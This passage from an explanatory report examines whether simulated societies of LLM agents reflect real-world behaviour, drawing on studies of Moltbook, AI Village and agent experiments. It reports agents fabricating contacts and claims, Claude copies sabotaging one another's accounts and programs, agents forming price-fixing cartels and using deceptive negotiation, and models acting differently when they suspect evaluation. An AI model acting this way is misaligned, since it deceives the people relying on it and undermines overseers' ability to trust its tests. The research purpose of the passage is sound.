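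This proof holds for any language model and any prompt layout because it assumes nothing about what the agents will try to do. It also shows that an agent that asks for the 7 units it needs will always get them. But it cannot show that the agent will ask, and the agents in the GPT-5-mini town neglected their own survival.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a method that follows the same principle. It treats the language model as a box that might return anything, and checks the program around it. The paper's own method concerns the consistency of shared records, which can fail if, for instance, two agents read the same balance and both spend it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses a lighter method that checks individual messages against rules while the system runs. This is practical in a live system but does not cover every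 state the system could reach.

Proving what the agents will do together requires a mathematical model of them. *ATL\*AS* (2025) checks what groups of agents can achieve, such as whether two fishers could keep a lake's fish from dying out whatever the other three did. The user must supply a formal description of the whole system, and the work grows quickly with the system's size, since ten agents with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that the two multi-agent verification studies it reviewed both simplified the problem by treating the system as a single sequence of steps rather than as agents acting at the same time.

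A description of this kind is hard to write for a language model. An operator could fit one to measured behaviour, such as the conformity curves used to predict opinions, and prove that a society of such agents never gets stuck. The proof would be valid for the curves, but it would apply to the real agents only while they kept following them. GPT-5.2's reaction to bullet points shows that a small change can be enough to make an agent stop following its curve.

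## Judging whether the result holds outside the simulation

A simulated society that passes a robustness audit may still be a poor guide to what happens outside the simulation. For its results to carry over, agents that stand in for people have to behave as people do, and agents studied as AI systems have to behave the same way on real platforms as they did in the simulation.

### Agents in place of people

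*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares agents with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperating neighbours gained 7 points each. A defector gained 10 from a cooperator, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. In one network everyone had 4 neighbours, and in the other they had between 2 and 16. The researchers kept the networks and payoffs and put a language model in each of the 600 or so places. They called the choices "green" and "brown" to make the model less likely to recognise the game and play from what it had read about it.

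Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation, and the researchers continued with the one that most closely matched the human participants, a version of Llama 4. Among both its agents and the people, cooperation fell over the early rounds and then levelled off. It was also about equal on both networks, although theory had predicted more cooperation on the uneven one.

Individual agents matched people less well. On the four-neighbour network, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between individuals. The agents averaged 29 per cent and varied much less, with a standard deviation of 7 points. After defecting, they also responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the figures closer to the human ones but did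 not correct this response.

The match in the overall course is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the model for producing that match. But they chose it using the four-neighbour network, so the result on the other network is a fairer test. The mismatch in responses would matter most to someone testing a policy. For example, a programme that pays some players to cooperate in every round affects everyone else through their response to cooperative neighbours, and on the four-neighbour network the simulated defectors would respond in the wrong direction.

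*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* tests a simulation of a whole community. The researchers ran a simulated technology forum 30 times, for 30 days each, and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods on Voat, a site that worked like Reddit. A classifier scored the toxicity of each message from 0 to 1.

| | Simulated forum | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
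| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of opening posts by the most active 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Connected pairs of users who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The simulation matched Voat in its numbers of users and opening posts, and almost all its topics had a counterpart there. But the researchers had set the rates of activity and turnover using other periods from the same forum, and had given the agents links that Voat's users had shared, so these matches mainly show that the set-up worked.

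The larger errors concern how users behaved towards one another. The agents had no memory of earlier encounters, so they had little reason to seek out the same partners again. A cap on each agent's actions also made it hard for a few agents to dominate, as a few users did on Voat. Opening posts were almost four times as toxic as those on Voat, but comments were less toxic, so average toxicity was only a fifth too high. A moderator who tested a filter on opening posts in this simulation would therefore overestimate how much it would reduce toxicity on Voat.

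### Do the individuals have to be right?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations of human behaviour and found that 15 had checked their realism only by subjective judgement, sometimes that of another language model. Most studies relied on a single run. The title of the review's final version, which appeared in 2026, describes validation as "the central challenge" for the field.

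A simulation has *operational validity* if its output is accurate enough for its purpose. By this standard, even careful comparisons with data often test the wrong thing. For example, a simulation built to compare feed algorithms might be shown to produce posts that read like real ones, even though the algorithms respond to who reacts to whom and ignore style.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make social simulations, which were already hard to validate, even harder to validate. Nobody can inspect why an agent acted as it did. The models tend to portray social groups as stereotypes, and they may reproduce an event from their training data when the simulation was supposed to generate it. With older simulations, researchers could build trust by fitting a detailed model closely to data or by keeping a model so simple that anyone could follow its mechanism, as Schelling did, but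 societies of language models are hard to fit to data and far from simple.

Wu and colleagues reply that a simulation can sometimes reproduce a collective pattern without modelling individuals accurately. Simulated birds that follow three simple rules form convincing flocks, and a version of Schelling's model with language-model agents produced segregation. But they add that many patterns depend on how much individuals differ from one another.

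The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, which they cite, shows why. In the model, each person in a crowd joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If the thresholds in a crowd of 100 are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot. If everyone had roughly the average threshold of 50, nobody would start. A simulation could therefore reproduce the average threshold and still fail to predict the riot. For this kind of question, the narrow spread among the Prisoner's Dilemma agents is a more serious fault than their lower average.

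The reply therefore holds for some uses of simulated people, and researchers still have to show that theirs is one of them. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, sort the uses by how much support they have. They see real value in training games, where a plausible story is enough. They consider exploring hypotheses defensible if the simulated pattern passes a robustness audit. For causal explanations, they would allow language models only as limited parts of a simulation with explicit rules, and researchers must then test that simulation against data at several levels. They find no adequate support for precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results.

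### What Moltbook's agents did unprompted

The natural comparison for agents studied as AI systems is with agents on real platforms. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. Within days, posts appeared about machine consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and the end of humanity, and many people took them for the agents' own ideas. Security researchers then found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Journalists reported that a flaw also let people post directly as any agent.

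Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The software behind the agents, OpenClaw, wakes them on a regular schedule, at intervals of four hours or more on Moltbook, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how regularly each agent posted:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

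Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li counted the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of the six viral topics started with a clearly autonomous agent. Three started with irregular posters and one with an agent in the middle range, and Li could not classify the first posters of the other two.

This measure is rough, because OpenClaw agents decide each time they wake whether to post. Suppose an agent that wakes every four hours posts five times in a row, then skips nine wake-ups before posting again. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is about 1.3, so it counts as human-influenced although nobody prompted it. Conversely, an agent that posts every four hours would not count as human-influenced, even if its owner had told it to found a religion.

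Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. The main check was a shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents, but Li's accounts of it conflict. In one, irregular posters returned first, and in another, the agents on schedules did. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that people steered only 15 to 20 per cent of active posters to some degree. The samples differ, but this estimate is too far from Li's to rely on either.

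Some evidence against the viral stories doesn't depend on timing. Li cites an investigation that traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed. Many agents wrote about "my human", but the platform's instructions had suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". The religion in *Project Sid* also began with people, who had told 20 agents to spread it.

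The agents' ordinary behaviour was less dramatic. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, and only about 1 per cent of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. These figures include agents that people were steering. In *OpenLife*, whose six agents also used OpenClaw, most messages were reactions to people or other agents, and few were self-initiated. OpenClaw's default instructions told agents that they had no independent goals, and agents using them tended to stay silent when idle. How much an agent does unprompted therefore depends partly on its standing instructions.

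For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts from Moltbook over eight months. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. As on human forums, a few posts attracted most of the comments, and interest faded as a post aged. But a post with ten times as many comments received about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

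*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) cautions that the patterns shared by agent and human societies can arise in many kinds of network. Reproducing them in a simulated forum is therefore weak evidence that agents form human-like societies.

### Simulated failures in the open

AI Village makes it easier to tell what agents were instructed to do from what they did on their own initiative, because the organisers set the agents' goals and record their actions. Each agent has its own computer and internet access. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes 16 goals that 19 models pursued between April and December. People could join the agents' chat until the organisers closed it to them during the third month.

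The model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents believed in it for more than eight hours of work. Claude agents later tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. The organisers had asked for work on poverty and a game, not false claims. Kozobarich reports that one of these claims began with a polite rejection from the charity Heifer International and grew until the agents were telling others that the charity was using their tool to check more than 100 million people.

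Tekofsky's team also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. In 64 cases, or about six in 10,000, an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. This undercounts false claims, because agents often made them without stating that they intended to. Tekofsky calls the events existence proofs. They show that a failure can happen, but they give little idea of how often it would happen elsewhere, because AI Village had only one copy of each model and one accumulated memory.

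Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on sabotage inspired by behaviour the company had seen in deployment, though it gives no details of the original case. Three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without knowing about one another. They mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction, disabled their accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing their programs.

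The evidence that AI agents fix prices is stronger in simulation than outside it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's business simulations. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists a different weakness in Project Vend, where an agent ran a real shop. People manipulated the agent into giving away stock, which would not have happened in a simulation without dishonest customers.

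| Failure in simulations | Evidence from real platforms |
|---|---|
| False beliefs spread through a group | Seen in AI Village |
| Agents invent facts to persuade others | Seen in AI Village |
| Agents with conflicting tasks sabotage one another | Anthropic saw related behaviour in deployment |
| Agents fix prices | Neither Tekofsky nor Kozobarich reports a case |
| A whole population starves or runs out of energy | No comparable test |

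The last row is a gap in the evidence, so it is no reason for reassurance. Agents in *Emergence World* died if they failed to recharge, while an agent in AI Village runs as long as the organisers keep it going. On Moltbook, an agent can disappear because its owner loses interest. Before applying a simulated failure to a real system, an operator should check whether the pressure that caused it exists there. If agents have to pay for their own computing from what they earn, the results from the starving towns become more relevant.

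### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a simulation may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In an October 2025 press report, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when someone was evaluating it.

Reading what agents write is an unreliable way to check whether they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this awareness in the models' internal activity as well as their text. A simple classifier could detect the signs inside every model tested, with best scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal representations could differ from what they wrote. In the one model family the researchers followed through training, the signs were present before any fine-tuning, so removing them may be difficult.

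The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks in simulated robot control. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24 per cent of the episodes in which the model suspected a test were unsafe, compared with 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused that difference and arose in a fifth of episodes, the test would show an unsafe rate of 36 per cent when the rate without suspicion was 39. But the difference could have another cause. For example, an especially blatant hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall, and in one episode a model called the environment "a simulated eval" but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

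Suspicion appeared in 19 per cent of single exchanges but only 6 per cent of episodes where a model controlled the robot step by step. This is mildly encouraging for long simulations, but most of the cases came from one model, and the count includes only suspicions in visible reasoning.

Neither study tested a society, where one agent's suspicion that the world is simulated might spread to the others, as the belief in o3's contact list did. An operator could check whether such suspicion affects outcomes by telling the agents in some runs that the world is real and in others that it is simulated. If the outcomes differ, awareness is a problem. If they don't, it could still be one, because the agents may not have believed what they were told.

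Agents can also mistake the real world for a simulation. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025, agents in AI Village often assumed they were in training or an evaluation, and one referred to the date "in this simulation" while working on the real internet. An agent that thinks real people are part of a test may be less careful with them, so suspecting a test could worsen behaviour outside the simulation, even if it improves behaviour inside it.

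### When the models change

A result that is accurate for current models can stop holding when newer ones are released. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, with 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. In another experiment, four agents had to pool facts that each held separately to find the better of two options. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups on the other models. If researchers had concluded from the earlier models that groups of agents cannot pool what they know, they would have been wrong after one release.

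Newer models do not always behave better. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. An operator therefore cannot assume that a fault will lessen or a good result will hold in the next release.

An experiment repeated with new models can easily differ from the original in other ways too. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes a second AI Village fundraiser, which used newer models and a similar number of hours but raised less than the first in 2025. However, people had taken an active part in the chat during the first fundraiser, while the second was meant to test full autonomy. Kozobarich adds that the later agents had rules against contacting strangers and spent much of their effort proving that the campaign was genuine. The lower total is therefore weak evidence about the models.

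Results that follow from the rules last longer than results that depend on the model. Whichever model they run on, ten agents that care only about their own users have no reason to contribute to the common pot, and a catch limit enforced by the simulator protects the fish. To check other results, the operator can rerun the same worlds, with the same seeds and pass marks, on each new model before it joins the society. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, the operator can instead go on using the version that passed. This works only if the operator chooses all the agents, because in an open market other people will upgrade theirs.
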